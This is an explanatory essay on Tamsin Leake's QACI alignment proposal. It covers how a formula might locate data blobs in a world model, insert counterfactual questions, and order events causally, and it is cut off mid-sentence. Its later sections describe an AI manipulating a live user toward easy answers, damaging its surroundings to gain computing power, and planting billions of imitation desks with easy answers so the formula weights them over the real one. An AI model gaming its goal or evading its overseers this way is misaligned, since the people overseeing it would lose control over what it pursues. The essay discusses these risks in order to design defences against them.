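# Tamsin Leake on locating data, causality and counterfactuals in the QACI alignment proposal

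## What is QACI, and why must it find data inside a model of the world?

QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, is a proposal for giving a very capable AI a goal that people could safely let it pursue. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the aims their makers intend. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, proposed it in October 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the field's discussion. The goal is a mathematical expression that refers to one person, at a moment before the AI's launch, and to the answer that person would have given to a question they never received. This way, nobody has to write human values down.

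Orthogonal, the research organisation that Leake founded, wants to build a formal goal whose pursuit would lead to good worlds, and to design an AI that takes any formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. QACI is Orthogonal's best candidate for that goal. Leake insists on defining the goal mathematically because an informal definition leaves room for interpretation, and a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could choose whichever interpretation is easiest to satisfy.

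A first mathematical version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, followed in December 2022. In March 2023 Leake published a short post on the remaining technical problems: locating data, establishing causal order and inserting counterfactuals. Orthogonal, a non-profit based in Europe, began that spring. On May 5 Leake, writing under the forum name carado (2023), called its announcement recent in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*. Julia Persson then joined Leake to work out full definitions. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023), Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

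### The procedure

In a story that Leake wrote to explain the scheme, the user is a woman called Cindy, who understands how it works, as the scheme requires. Her computer uses her webcam, and perhaps other sources, to generate a one-gigabyte file of random data, called the question, and displays it to her. Cindy considers it (the original proposal allows her a day) and saves a reply, called the answer. The main part of the AI's code does nothing until the answer exists, and then the AI launches.

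The file is a gigabyte of noise, so the real exchange carries no useful message. It matters because a different message could have taken the noise's place. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake has the person check whether the file looks random. If it does, events are taking their ordinary course and there is no real question to work on. If the file holds readable text, the person can conclude that they are inside the counterfactual and starts working on the question.

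The AI's goal depends on that second case. Suppose the file had contained the words "what should the utility function be?", padded with blank spaces to one gigabyte. Cindy would have written some answer, and the AI is to maximise whatever utility function that answer specifies. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. Leake has since described the person in the interval as a function from one-gigabyte strings to one-gigabyte strings. On this account, the core idea would have made sense before the industrial revolution to anyone willing to imagine letters that travel back in time to a past self.

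Nobody could work out what an AI should want in a day, so Cindy can return an unfinished answer in the form of a mathematical expression that contains another call to the same interval, with her notes as the new question. The next Cindy starts the same day with no memory of the previous one, but with up to a gigabyte of notes. She can pass the work on again, until one of them declares it done. Leake regards this as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they had thought for much longer. The users have as many rounds as they need inside the counterfactual, whereas in the real world someone else may build a dangerous AI before they finish.

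Longer chains also make accidents more likely. One reader of Cindy's story pointed out that after enough rounds a truck will hit some Cindy on her walk, or a coffee cup will fall on the keyboard and type nonsense into the answer. Leake suggested asking a thousand Cindys slightly different versions of the question at each step and discarding garbled replies. The same reader raised a worse possibility, that somebody builds a hostile AI during one of the imagined days and it seizes the answer channel. Leake had little answer to this beyond hoping that it would not happen within the interval.

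### Coordinates for a person

The two files work as coordinates that identify which thing in the world the AI's knowledge has to be about. The AI may learn about Cindy in any way it can, including by asking her or scanning her brain. One early reader objected that random data would reveal very little of what is in a brain. That is true, but the scheme does not use the files as a training example from which the AI should learn what Cindy is like.

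Leake took part of the idea from PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), an earlier proposal in which the AI searches its model of the world for the agent that created it and then adopts that agent's goals. This search needs mathematical criteria for identifying the right agent, and bad criteria might select a nearby fly or evolution. A string of bits is easier to identify because it either matches or doesn't. A gigabyte allows 2 to the power of eight billion different strings, so chance will not produce the same one twice. Leake calls a string used as a marker in this way a blob. According to a comment under Orthogonal's statement of its theory of change, physical things such as diamonds or strawberries are very hard to define in a way that still works if one's physics changes, whereas pure information should depend on physics much less.

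QACI places the interval before the AI's launch because nothing the AI does can change what Cindy would have written on a day already past. Leake argues in the dialogue that a simpler design, in which the AI questions the living user through a screen, would give the AI a reason to manipulate the user or the interface until it received whatever answer was easiest to satisfy. The drawback of using a past interval is that the AI serves Cindy's values as they stood that day. Leake accepts this, arguing that a reasonable person would use the answer to secure room for reflection and changes of mind, not to fix their current tastes permanently. The protection against manipulation also depends on the AI's goal picking out the real interval and not a later imitation, so the formula has to distinguish what came before the launch from what came after.

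### A formula that nobody computes

Taken literally, the goal requires computing the whole history of the universe up to Cindy's desk, and then a second run of events with another file on her computer. No machine could do that, and *a rough sketch* calls its own formula ["highly uncomputable"]. The AI is supposed to estimate the result instead. Leake gives the example of a boy called Shinji, sitting in a room in a universe that began from some simple initial state. She asks whether he is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. An exact answer would require computing that universe from its beginning, but anyone who knows Shinji can make a decent guess.

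*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) defends this at more length. A goal does not need to contain human values, on this view; it needs to point to them firmly, because a sufficiently capable AI will come to understand those values anyway and can take the shortcut from the formula to what it refers to. I think of a legal will that leaves a house to "my eldest grandchild": 

the words have a definite meaning even if the lawyer who drafts them has never heard the child's name. The argument disposes of the complaint that the formula is uncomputable. It does not show that the AI's early guesses will be good enough to act on. A reader beneath the post asked what would prevent a catastrophic mistake while the AI is still too weak to understand its goal but confident enough to do something, and the author's reply went no further than a suggestion to adapt an existing safety principle.

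The way the AI is meant to combine its guesses gives some protection. Let M stand for a model of what Cindy would return, P(M) for its probability, and U(M, A) for the score that the resulting utility function gives to an action A. Leake does not want the AI to pick the most probable M and then the best action under it. It should look for the action with the highest value of

Σ P(M) · U(M, A),

where the sum runs over all the models. Suppose one model has probability 0.6 and scores a drastic action at 1, while the remaining models score it at 0. Its total is 0.6. A milder action that every model scores at 0.8 beats it. This caution is only as good as the probabilities that go into it.

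### Worlds as programs

Unlike Cindy, who can point to her laptop, a formula has no location to start from, so it has to describe possible worlds and then pick out a file within them. To describe the worlds, QACI borrows from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then combines the programs' predictions of what comes next in proportion to their weights. In QACI, each program computes a whole possible universe, and a program together with its weight is a world-hypothesis.

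The alternative is the universal program, a single program that runs all programs by taking turns among them. Every computable world then occurs somewhere in this one computation, and the task is to specify where in it Cindy's laptop is. Locations need weights too, because such a program may contain copies of the same person at infinitely many locations, as Leake has noted in a comment. Leake prefers to weight the nth step of the computation by 1/n². These weights have a finite sum, and they shrink slowly enough that a world that takes a long time to compute still gets non-negligible weight.

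In March 2023, Leake tentatively favoured separate world-hypotheses because the scheme requires a way to refer to the first instance of the AI, which is easier when each world is its own program.

### What the formula has to do

The March 2023 post uses q for the question blob, r for the answer blob and G for the AI. Leake needs a formula that can do the following:

- locate q, r and G inside a world-hypothesis;
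- keep only those locations where q comes causally before r, and r before G (in symbols, q < r < G);
- put another string in the place of q and read off the r that results;
- possibly, locate the AI's action as well and test alternatives to it.

The sign "<" stands for a partial order, so some pairs of events may have no order, as when neither could have affected the other. The item about the AI's action concerns embedded agency, the problem that an AI is part of the world it reasons about, and Leake listed it only in case it proved necessary. In the later design, the AI returns a single action, such as a Linux command, and then halts. Leake and Persson mention that one could locate this action too, but they doubt that doing so would help much with the failures they worry about.

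The post drew one comment, from a reader who asked for a less abstract explanation, with examples of "q, a, and G" and how they connect to measurable things. (By "a" the commenter presumably meant the answer, which the post calls r.) Such a limited response was not unusual. Under Leake's announcement of Orthogonal, another reader regretted how little LessWrong's commenters engaged with this research, and attributed it to posts that seem to demand a sophisticated technical reply.

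In Cindy's story, the blob q is her gigabyte of random data. It has about eight billion bits, each of which is a physical state of a storage device in her computer on a particular day. The blob r is the reply file she saves later, and G is the AI program that starts once r exists. The formula has to find G as well, so G needs its own marker. For this, Leake and Persson use a very large file made after the question and before the launch, which might include the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and an explanation of QACI itself.

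A technician could read all of these off the hardware and note the times. But no instrument can record the counterfactual, in which Cindy and the computer are the same but the drive holds 36 characters of text followed by almost a billion spaces. The formula has to pick out the file she would have saved in that case.

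## How can a formula find one string of data in a physical world?

A world-hypothesis computes particles, fields or cells without labelling any of them as a file, so a place and a date are not enough to locate Cindy's question. Leake's March 2023 post, *QACI*, also counts the encoding as part of a location. The encoding specifies which physical states, such as electric charges, stand for 1 and which for 0, in what order to read them, and how to undo whatever the device did to the data before storing it.

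Most of the difficulty comes from the encoding, because someone who can choose any encoding can read any string out of anything. With a long enough code book, they could "find" Cindy's file in a bucket of sand. A useful definition has to favour the encoding that the drive's makers used over such a code book.

Leake expects the search to return a list of weighted hypotheses rather than a single location, such as a 40% chance that the blob is here and a 25% chance that it is there. Each hypothesis also includes a way to replace the blob with another string. Several hypotheses might be acceptable at once, because Cindy's computer both stores and displays the file, so copies of the data exist in more than one part of the machine.

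QACI's output is still fairly convenient to look for, since it is a file that one can read as a mathematical expression. The output would be harder to "grab" in *CCS*, a later proposal to simulate a whole civilisation instead of one person's day.

### Carving functions

In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* (December 2022), Leake tries to locate data using "carving functions". A "carver" takes a world and a piece of data and returns a set of ways to split that world into the data and "everything else". Each split comes with one function that extracts data "in the same way" from any other world, and another that puts different data back alongside "everything else". The question and the answer each need their own pair of functions. The formula measures the simplicity of all four functions together, which favours functions that are simple and resemble each other. It ignores the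 simplicity of "everything else".

Leake expected an extraction function to return garbage from the vast majority of other worlds, but hoped that the carvings that work would produce a signal stronger than the noise from all those that fail. The formula limits the size of each result so that one bad carving cannot determine the outcome by returning an enormous score.

The same post lists ways this could go wrong. The garbage might drown out the signal completely, or the scores might depend mostly on arbitrary details of how one encodes Turing machines, the abstract computers that run the programs. Leake's partial remedy was to show the counterfactual person two actions at a time, in both orders, and to trust a preference only if it was the same both times. More symmetries of this kind might cancel some of the noise. By March 2023 Leake thought that the carving functions seemed "wonky" and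 that the explanation of them might not be very good. The functions also provided no way to check which data came causally first.

### Splitting the world into the blob and the rest

In the dialogue that explains the later definition, Leake begins with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead by fixed rules. Here, a world-state is the set of live cells. To locate a blob in it, one could collect all the programs that take the grid as input and return the blob. The collection includes both good and bad programs, so Leake weights each by its Kolmogorov simplicity. The sum of the weights measures how much the blob is present in that world-state. A world without Cindy's file gets a tiny sum, so searching for the file also helps pick out the right world-hypothesis.

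The fuller version asks more of the program, now called f. From a world-state ω it has to return both the blob b and a second bitstring, τ (tau), which holds everything in the world-state except the blob:

f(ω) = (b, τ)

A partner program, g, rebuilds a world-state from τ and any blob of the same length. Leake and Persson accept a pair of programs only if f can read back whatever blob g has put in. Apart from factors for distance in time and for how similar the rebuilt world is to the original, the weight of a pair is

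K(f, g) / (running time of g + running time of f),

where K stands for Kolmogorov simplicity. In one definition of K that they suggest, a description of k bits that yields the object after n steps contributes an amount proportional to 1/(2ᵏ(n + 1))². Each extra bit of description therefore cuts the contribution to a quarter.

τ carries no complexity penalty, however long it is. It has to be about as large as the universe, and f and ω fully determine its contents. The world-hypothesis is already penalized for the complexity of the world, and penalizing τ as well would add roughly the same huge penalty to good and bad locations.

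The formula has to penalize long versions of f, because a long f could contain the blob. In the crudest case, f ignores the world and prints Cindy's file from its own text, so it would find the file even in an empty universe. The read-back rule excludes this f, because it would still print the old file after g had inserted a new one.

A subtler cheat passes that test. Suppose f reads eight billion bits from the sand and flips some of them according to a stored list, chosen so that the result is Cindy's file. With the same list, g can write any other file into the sand, and f will read it back correctly. The only penalty on these programs is for their length. Cindy's file is random, so the list can't be compressed to much less than the length of the file, and f needs about eight billion bits to store it. A program that describes how a laptop stores data should need far fewer. Leake writes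 that the simplicity weight "encourages" programs to find the blob's complexity in the world instead of containing it themselves.

The dialogue gives no real argument for penalizing long running times, but Cindy's reply shows one use for the penalty. The formula is given the question in advance, but not the answer. Any eight billion physical bits spell out some string, and without a further requirement each of these strings would qualify as a reply. Leake and Persson therefore require the reply to begin with a signature, a string of 2³¹ bits (about 268 megabytes) that a function computes from the rest of the reply and the question. The program f might then calculate the signature itself instead of finding it in the world. They intend the function to be slow to compute, so that the penalty would count against f if it did this.

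The penalty for slow programs is mild, however. Under the measure above, making a program a trillion times slower lowers its weight about as much as adding twenty bits to its description. Leake and Persson say they may eventually find a more formal way to check that f and g are not computing the signature.

### A world of six cells

Suppose the world-state is 101100, the blob is 11, and the file occupies cells 3 and 4. The intended f reads those two cells. A rival f reads cells 1 and 3 and also finds 11. Their results differ only when someone replaces the blob with 00.

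| Program | Cells it reads | Blob it finds | τ | World after inserting 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended f | 3 and 4 | 11 | 1000 | 100000 |
| Rival f | 1 and 3 | 11 | 0100 | 000100 |

With the rival, the insertion changes cell 1, which was never part of the file, and leaves 01 in cells 3 and 4. If those cells held Cindy's question, she would open a file that matched neither the original noise nor the new question. Leake calls this a naive mislocation: nobody arranged it, and the counterfactual comes out garbled. (Mislocations that some agent has arranged on purpose need other defences.)

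Simplicity helps little in so small a world because the blob has only two bits. "Cells 1 and 3" is about as short as "cells 3 and 4", and "print 11" may be shorter than either.

A long random file is much less likely than a short one to match the contents of a wrong place by chance. A random file of n bits is equally likely to be any of 2ⁿ strings. If a wrong place is chosen before the computer generates the file, and shares no cells with it, the file matches the contents of that place with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This is one in four for two bits, about one in a million for twenty, and negligible for Cindy's gigabyte.

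f can find the string in many wrong places. Even if f may read only consecutive cells, a tape of a million random cells will contain, on average, about one accidental copy of a given 20-bit string. For a 40-bit string, the chance of finding any copy is about one in a million.

The argument extends to every program that reads only cells outside the file. Each matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the weights of all programs total at most 1, so the expected weight of the accidental matches is at most 2⁻ⁿ. An intended location that takes k bits to describe has a simplicity weight of roughly 4⁻ᵏ. This is far greater than the accidental matches' expected weight if n is much larger than 2k, and directions to a file on a laptop are unlikely to take billions of bits.

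This argument does not apply to places that partly overlap with the file. In the toy world, a program that reads cells 1 and 4 always gets the second bit right and gets the first right only by chance, so it works for half of all two-bit files. A program that reads all but one bit of Cindy's file from the right place, and takes the remaining bit from elsewhere, also works half the time, however long the file is. Such programs need extra instructions for the exception, which lowers their weight. They would also do little harm, because Cindy would receive the new question with at most one wrong bit.

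### Finding the question and the answer in the same way

The formula has to find several blobs, and it would be odd to read one from a laptop's memory and the next from ripples on a pond. Leake and Persson discourage this with a location prior, ξ (xi), which is information that all the searches can use. In their example, ξ describes how to extract the contents of a particular laptop's memory from physics, so each search has to add only a date and a range of memory.

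Suppose, using invented numbers, that the description of the laptop takes 10,000 bits and each date and range takes 200. Locating the question and the answer separately would take 20,400 bits. With a shared prior the total is 10,400, because the formula counts the laptop's description only once. Reading the answer from the pond would require a second full encoding. The prior thus favours an answer that the formula finds "in a similar way" to the question, as the carving functions previously did by measuring four functions together.

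The prior could also contain the blobs themselves. In Leake's dialogue, one character proposes favouring priors that share information with the large files that help identify our world, such as a copy of Wikipedia. Another rejects this because the programs could then return those files as constants without finding them in the world. The definition therefore weights ξ by its own simplicity, so a prior that contained a gigabyte of noise would be penalised for all of it.

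### Whether the right locations outweigh the wrong ones

Kolmogorov simplicity gives every location some weight, including the wrong ones. Leake mentions "boltzmann blobs", presumably by analogy with Boltzmann brains, the hypothetical brains that random fluctuations would assemble if a universe lasted long enough. Leake hopes naive mislocations will not matter much, because the formula averages the scores from all locations by weight and the signal from the correct ones should be stronger than the noise.

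The calculation with 2⁻ⁿ supports this hope for a long random question blob, and the way the formula treats answers also helps. The formula interprets each answer as a piece of mathematics and ignores any that make no sense as mathematics, which presumably includes most garbled files. A garbled answer that happens to define a scoring function can still only give an action a score between 0 and 1.

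Nobody has estimated how much weight the correct locations would receive, and the noise from wrong locations may favour some actions over others. Suppose the correct locations have a total weight of 0.001 and score action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.2, which gives A a lead of 0.0007. Wrong locations with a hundred times as much total weight do no harm if they score both actions equally on average. But if they favour B by just 0.01 on average, B gains 0.001 relative to A, which is enough to win. Such a bias is easy to imagine, because the accidental answers that make sense as mathematics will tend to be short expressions, and many of them might, for example, score an action higher when its bits encode a larger number.

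Leake and Persson also rescale the scoring functions that come from each question location so that their weights add up to 1. This keeps a question location from losing weight merely because its answer is hard to find. But it also helps wrong question locations, because if a false question leads only to a few faint, accidental answers, the formula scales those up too. The scheme then depends almost entirely on finding the question correctly, and a character in the dialogue says only that they "hope" this is enough.

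### Too much caution, and the missing experiment

A reader of Cindy's story worried that an AI given such a list of locations might do nothing forever out of caution, because it could never be sure which world the formula referred to. I doubt that uncertainty alone would have this effect. An AI that picks the action with the best weighted score can ignore every location that scores all actions alike, even if these hold 99% of the weight, and choose based on the remaining 1%. It would do nothing if the plausible locations scored the actions so differently that doing nothing had the best average. *A rough sketch* offers one way to avoid this, since the AI's single decision may be a request to run it again with different inputs.

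A commenter on carado's account of Orthogonal's plans wanted to see QACI applied to easier problems before anyone relied on it for alignment as a whole, arguing that a robust method should be able to do easy things before hard ones. The suggested problems included maximising diamonds and symbol grounding, the problem of connecting symbols to the things they stand for. Someone replying on Orthogonal's behalf pointed out that QACI now scores actions instead of worlds, so a weaker system could return something modest, such as a textbook or written advice. They also called maximising diamonds a harder problem than alignment. They did not address symbol grounding, although finding a known string in a physical world is close to the simplest case of it.

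The request fits with a remark at the end of the post *QACI*, where Leake writes that blob location might be open to experiment to some extent. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Leake's index of the research, *the QACI alignment plan*, has a heading for the blob location problem but none for experiments, and the open tasks listed at the end of the dialogue are all theoretical.

A small trial would not require an AI. One could plant random strings of different lengths in a Game of Life grid, run every program up to some size with a time limit, and record how much weight goes to programs that read the planted cells and how much goes to other programs. This would at least measure signal against noise in one simple world, where the proposal now relies on hope.

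## What does it mean to replace the data with something else?

Once the formula has located Cindy's file, it has to describe a world that is the same except for that file. In a laboratory, an experimenter makes such a comparison by changing one setting of the apparatus from outside. A world-hypothesis includes the laboratory and the experimenter, so nobody is outside it to change anything. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built much of the modern theory of causation around interventions, wrote that in a model of the whole universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear".

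Myrvold, in *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement*, discusses this remark and the difficulty behind it. If the laws of physics are deterministic both forwards and backwards in time, the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. Two exact histories that differ in Cindy's file must then differ at every earlier moment too, so no history has exactly the real past and a different file.

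Myrvold's solution is to use an incomplete description of the world. A physicist can leave a device out of the equations, treat its setting as given, and compare what follows from two settings. A description that includes the device can be consistent with this comparison if it is slightly imprecise, because two histories may then match to many decimal places until the device acts, and diverge afterwards. Randomising devices, which the physicist John Bell, quoted by Myrvold, called "forgetting machines", are especially suitable. If a device's output depends on whether the millionth decimal digit of some quantity is odd or even, a different output requires a different digit, and that digit is useless for predicting anything else.

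This makes a random file a good thing to vary. But QACI's formula works with complete world-states, so it has to specify one exact altered world.

One clearly defined way to change a physical world is to swap some atoms for others and work out what follows under the laws of physics. This is rarely the change people have in mind. Someone who wonders how a picnic would have gone in the rain could imagine inserting a cloud above the park, but the guests would then see it appear from nowhere. Cindy's file raises the same problem. The formula could change the bits on the drive, the copy on her screen, the webcam's output or the light that entered the webcam, and the laws of physics do not determine which of these counts as "a different file".

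### Another branch of the same universe

The March 2023 post describes a possible way to avoid editing the world. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. If q came from quantum randomness, the counterfactual might be the branch in which q came out as a different string. In that branch, the webcam picked up different noise, and the contents of the drive and the screen match.

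The idea suits q because noise has few noticeable causes, so a branch can differ in q and match the real world in almost everything else up to that moment. The AI program G, by contrast, takes months of work to produce. In a branch where G is a substantially different program, its developers made different decisions, and much else will have changed with them. A branch where G is an arbitrary string would require a freak hardware failure.

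The randomness also has to fill the whole file. If Cindy's computer stretched a short random seed into a gigabyte, as many programs do, the generator, working normally, would produce only a tiny fraction of the possible files across all branches. The file containing the request for a utility function would almost certainly not be among them.

Even with a gigabyte of quantum noise, the text is far more likely to have been typed in by somebody than produced by chance. A formula that accepted any branch with the right words in the file would therefore mostly select branches where a prankster or an intruder wrote them. The formula must also require that the rest of the world has stayed the same.

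### Rebuilding the world around a new blob

In the later definition by Leake and Persson, the rest of the world is τ, which f leaves over when it takes the real blob b out of the real world-state ω. The read-back rule for f and its partner g covers τ too. For every blob b″ of the same length as b,

f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ).

So f has to recover both the new blob and the same τ. Once f, g and τ are fixed, only the blob can vary, and g becomes a counterfactual insertion function, γ(b″) = g(b″, τ). The rest of the formula uses only γ.

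In the toy world 101100, where the file 11 occupies cells 3 and 4, inserting 01 through the intended location gives 100100. Inserting it through the rival location, which uses cells 1 and 3, gives 001100. Both pass the test, because each version of f finds 01 and its own unchanged τ. But in the rival's world the real file still contains 11, so Cindy would find the original noise and conclude that nobody had asked her anything. In Leake's dialogue, one character asks whether the condition is circular, and another concedes that it may leave f and g too much freedom.

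The same freedom affects copies of the file. The toy world could instead be 101111, where cells 5 and 6 are a screen that displays the file. A program f can treat the screen as part of the rest of the world, or record only whether each screen cell matches the file, writing 0 for a match.

| How f treats the screen | τ | World after inserting 01 |
|---|---|---|
| As separate cells | 1011 | 100111 |
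| As a copy of the file | 1000 | 100101 |

Both versions pass again. When the file and the screen are separate cells, the new file sits beside a screen that still shows the old one, much like the cloud from nowhere. Treating the screen as a copy of the file gives the same world as the branch idea.

### Whether the original file restores the original world

Leake and Persson remark that γ can also locate the real world-state if given the real blob. Other parts of the formula rely on this, for instance to search for the question in the future of an earlier file. The conditions do not guarantee it, because they require f(ω) and f(g(b, τ)) to be equal, but the definition allows f to give the same output for two different worlds. So ω and g(b, τ) may differ.

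Suppose f reads cells 3 and 4 of 101100 as the blob, puts cells 1, 2 and 5 into τ, and ignores cell 6, while g always writes a 1 in cell 6. Every blob passes the test, yet reinserting the original 11 produces 101101 instead of 101100. In a more extreme case, f discards everything but the file and g fills the other cells with zeros. In Cindy's universe, this pair would preserve a gigabyte of data and erase everything else, including Cindy.

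Adding the condition g(f(ω)) = ω, which the intended pair already satisfies, would close the gap. An f that discards information could then meet the condition only if g stored or computed everything f had discarded, and the penalties for length and running time would count against such a pair. The condition would still not constrain what happens when g inserts a different file.

### Favouring worlds with a shared past

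For that, the definition relies on a function called SimilarPasts. Write F(x, y) for the share of mass that a world-state y has among the futures of x, and α for the initial state of the universe. Then

SimilarPasts(ω, ω′) = Σ F(α, p) · F(p, ω) · F(p, ω′),

where the sum runs over all possible past states p. A past state contributes a lot if it is prominent in the universe and leads readily to both worlds. The weight of a blob location includes this score, averaged over all blobs that g could insert.

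As an invented example, suppose an early state has mass 0.1 and leads to the real world and to two altered worlds, X and Y, with mass 0.01 each. A later state also has mass 0.1 but leads only to the real world and X, with mass 0.2 each. Y scores 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, and X scores 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00401. X's score is about 400 times higher because X split from the real world more recently.

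Leake and Persson expect the states that follow α in a quantum universe to correspond to many-worlds branches, so a good insertion function should return branches that separated from ours shortly before Cindy's file appeared. SimilarPasts should prefer the toy world where the screen and file agree, because ordinary histories lead to it. It should give almost no weight to a universe without Cindy.

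The proposed way of computing F undermines this. It runs the universe from α to see how strongly it reaches p after some number of steps, runs it from α again to see how strongly it reaches ω after more steps, and multiplies the results. The second run does not have to pass through p, so two branches with equal weight at the same step get the same score, whether they split from the real world a second ago or ten billion years ago. The score still penalises worlds that the universe hardly ever reaches, but it does not measure a shared past. Starting the second run from p instead of α seems to be the natural fix.

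The sketch also requires the branch idea. If the universe never reaches an edited world, that world has no futures under this measure, so the formula can't find an answer from Cindy there. A deterministic universe with a single history would therefore contain no usable counterfactuals.

Averaging over every possible blob works for q, because each string occurs in some branch with equal weight, but it causes trouble with data that is not random. The formula uses the same average to find the file that marks the AI, which may hold program code and a copy of Wikipedia. Nearly all the alternatives to that file are noise, and branches in which noise has replaced an encyclopedia have almost no weight. The correct location would therefore lose most of its score because of replacements that nobody wants to make. A code book that decodes quantum noise into Wikipedia would avoid this loss but incur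 a large penalty for its length, and nobody has worked out which penalty is larger.

### The dispute over under-defined counterfactuals

A critic raised the general worry behind Cindy's story before the full definitions existed. The critic, called "abram" in a later reply, is almost certainly Abram Demski, a researcher who has written about counterfactuals on the same forum. Demski asked how Leake thought about the "under-definedness" of counterfactuals. He suggested that if counterfactuals behave strangely, QACI will probably do something strange, because it has to rely on increasingly weird ones.

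Leake replied that the counterfactuals might be defined wrongly but would not be under-defined. The formula might find the blob in an unintended place or insert the question in an unintended way. If Demski meant that the AI might at first make bad guesses about a correct formula, Leake considered that a real problem too, and hoped for ways to check the guesses before releasing the AI. Demski answered that he meant the mathematics itself. Leake's other posts seemed to him to depend on machinery that nobody had yet, and he took their speculative tone as a sign that Leake knew this.

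Demski himself thought an AI should reason about counterfactuals the way humans would want it to, just as its values should approximate the values humans endorse. For QACI, this would mean staying uncertain among several definitions instead of committing to one, although he granted that managing the uncertainty raises complex questions. Leake agreed that much remained to be worked out but doubted that human intent belonged in this part of the system. In Leake's view, if the definition was implemented correctly, accuracy and ordinary utility maximisation should be enough. Another reader objected that this works only if the utility function is so demanding that nothing can maximise it without acquiring the traits Demski wanted.

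Leake is right that a completed formula has a definite value, however odd. But somebody still has to choose the formula, and accuracy can't guide that choice until somebody has said what the AI should be accurate about. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* illustrates the choice with a judge who tells a juror to disregard a remark, and compares four ways to imagine that the remark was never made. Two of them give very different results for Cindy. Pearl's "do" operator changes the file and leaves its causes alone, while standard conditioning treats readable text as evidence about where the file came from, and so leads to the prankster.

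Demski did not show that any particular definition fails, and the later design partly answers his point about increasing weirdness. When one Cindy passes her notes to the next, the formula returns to the same day and inserts a new file there, rather than building a counterfactual inside the previous one. Leake considered searching for the question again at each call but decided against it because errors in locating it might accumulate.

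The definition also averages over many pairs of f and g, so it already allows for some uncertainty about how to insert a file. But it weights every pair by one fixed standard, and Demski's proposal is about that standard. Asking Cindy which standard she endorses would not settle which one to use, because asking her anything through the formula already requires a working counterfactual.

### The AI's own action

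The last counterfactual on the March 2023 list is what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. An AI inside a deterministic world takes only one action, so imagining another raises the same difficulties as Cindy's file, and the AI also has to imagine the change in itself.

*A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* had suggested leaving the past user to solve this problem and to choose a decision theory (a theory of how an agent should choose). *one shot AI delegating embedded agency and decision theory* considers how that could work. The AI's actions cannot change the answer that a chain of Cindys would return. The AI might use its single action to launch another AI that gathers computing power and works on the same question.

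Scoring actions directly removes the counterfactual from the AI's choice. The AI can compare two actions by estimating the score the function gives each, without supposing that it has taken either. Leake also warns that such an AI does not care about the world around its hardware and might wreck it to get more computing power. The scheme therefore needs strong confinement, so that the chosen action is the AI's only meaningful influence on the world.

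The difficulty reappears in Cindy's answer, because her scoring function has to account for what a Linux command would do in order to score it sensibly. The formula gives the function the world-hypothesis and the location of the question, from which the function could in principle construct altered worlds. Leake expects the best action to be one that builds a more capable AI, which would have to reason about itself as part of the world. She relies on the first AI to recognise this and design its successor accordingly.

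## How can the formula ignore answers planted by the AI or by others?

Leake's March 2023 post treats accidents as less of a worry than adversarial mislocation, where an agent deliberately arranges a wrong location to steer the AI.

The AI has a motive to plant answers because its goal is to score well by whatever answer the formula finds. Cindy's answer may be hard to satisfy, and one that gave every action a perfect score would be much easier. The formula covers the whole history of the universe, including everything after the launch, so the AI or a successor could build billions of imitation desks, each with a copy of Cindy's question and an easy answer beside it. It could store these questions and answers in the simplest encoding that physics allows, so that very short programs would find them. The formula gives more weight to files that are easier to find, so the imitations might end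 up with nearly all the weight. A distant civilisation could do the same with answers that serve its own aims.

Leake wants the formula to find the real interval even if the AI fills almost all of its future light cone (the part of the universe it can still affect) with imitations.

### Counting only what came before the AI

In December 2022, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposed favouring question-and-answer processes that lie causally upstream of the AI. The March 2023 post turns this preference into a filter. The formula finds the first instance of the AI program, G, and counts only the intervals before it. The AI cannot build imitations before it exists, so none of them count.

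Suppose the search finds the question q at time 10 with weight 0.4 and at time 50 with weight 0.25. It finds the answer r at time 20 with weight 0.5 and at time 60 with weight 0.3. The AI starts at time 30.

| Question | Answer | Weight of the pair | Is q < r < G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Yes |
| 10 | 60 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | No, the answer comes after the AI |
| 50 | 20 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | No, the answer comes before the question |
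| 50 | 60 | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | No, both come after the AI |

The four pairs have a total weight of 0.52, of which only 0.20 remains. The pair at 50 and 60 is what a planted interval would look like. Its question and answer are in the right order, and only the comparison with G excludes it.

The post also allows a softer filter, which returns a degree of confidence instead of yes or no. If rejected pairs kept 5% of their weight here, they would have 0.016 against 0.20, which is tolerable. But against an AI that controls a galaxy, the real pair might start with 0.001 and the imitations with 0.3. The imitations would then keep 0.015, fifteen times the weight of the real pair.

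Ignoring planted answers also depends on finding the *first* G, because the AI can copy itself as easily as it can copy Cindy's desk. If the search gave the original a weight of 0.9 and a later copy at time 70 a weight of 0.1, both pairs with an answer at time 60 would pass whenever the formula used the later copy. Those pairs would make up about 9% of the surviving weight.

This is why Leake leaned towards separate world-hypotheses over the universal program. Within one world, "first" means an earlier step in that world's history, but in the universal program the order of steps also depends on when each world gets its turn to run. A civilisation in an unrelated world might run a copy of G at an earlier step than Cindy's computer does. If the formula took that copy as the first, it would discard the real interval.

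The later definition does use a separate initial state for each world. But its machine can run any program, so one of the permitted initial states runs the universal program, and that state gets considerable weight because its description is short.

### Two observations and a signature

Leake and Persson's published definition places the question between two very large files, called observations, μ₁ and μ₂, instead of locating G. They had the same doubts about tracking the AI's code as about locating its action. μ₂ is the file that serves as the AI's marker and dates from between the question and the launch, while μ₁ is a similar file from before the question.

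The formula first searches the whole universe for μ₁, then searches the futures of that world-state for both μ₂ and q. To put q before μ₂, it requires
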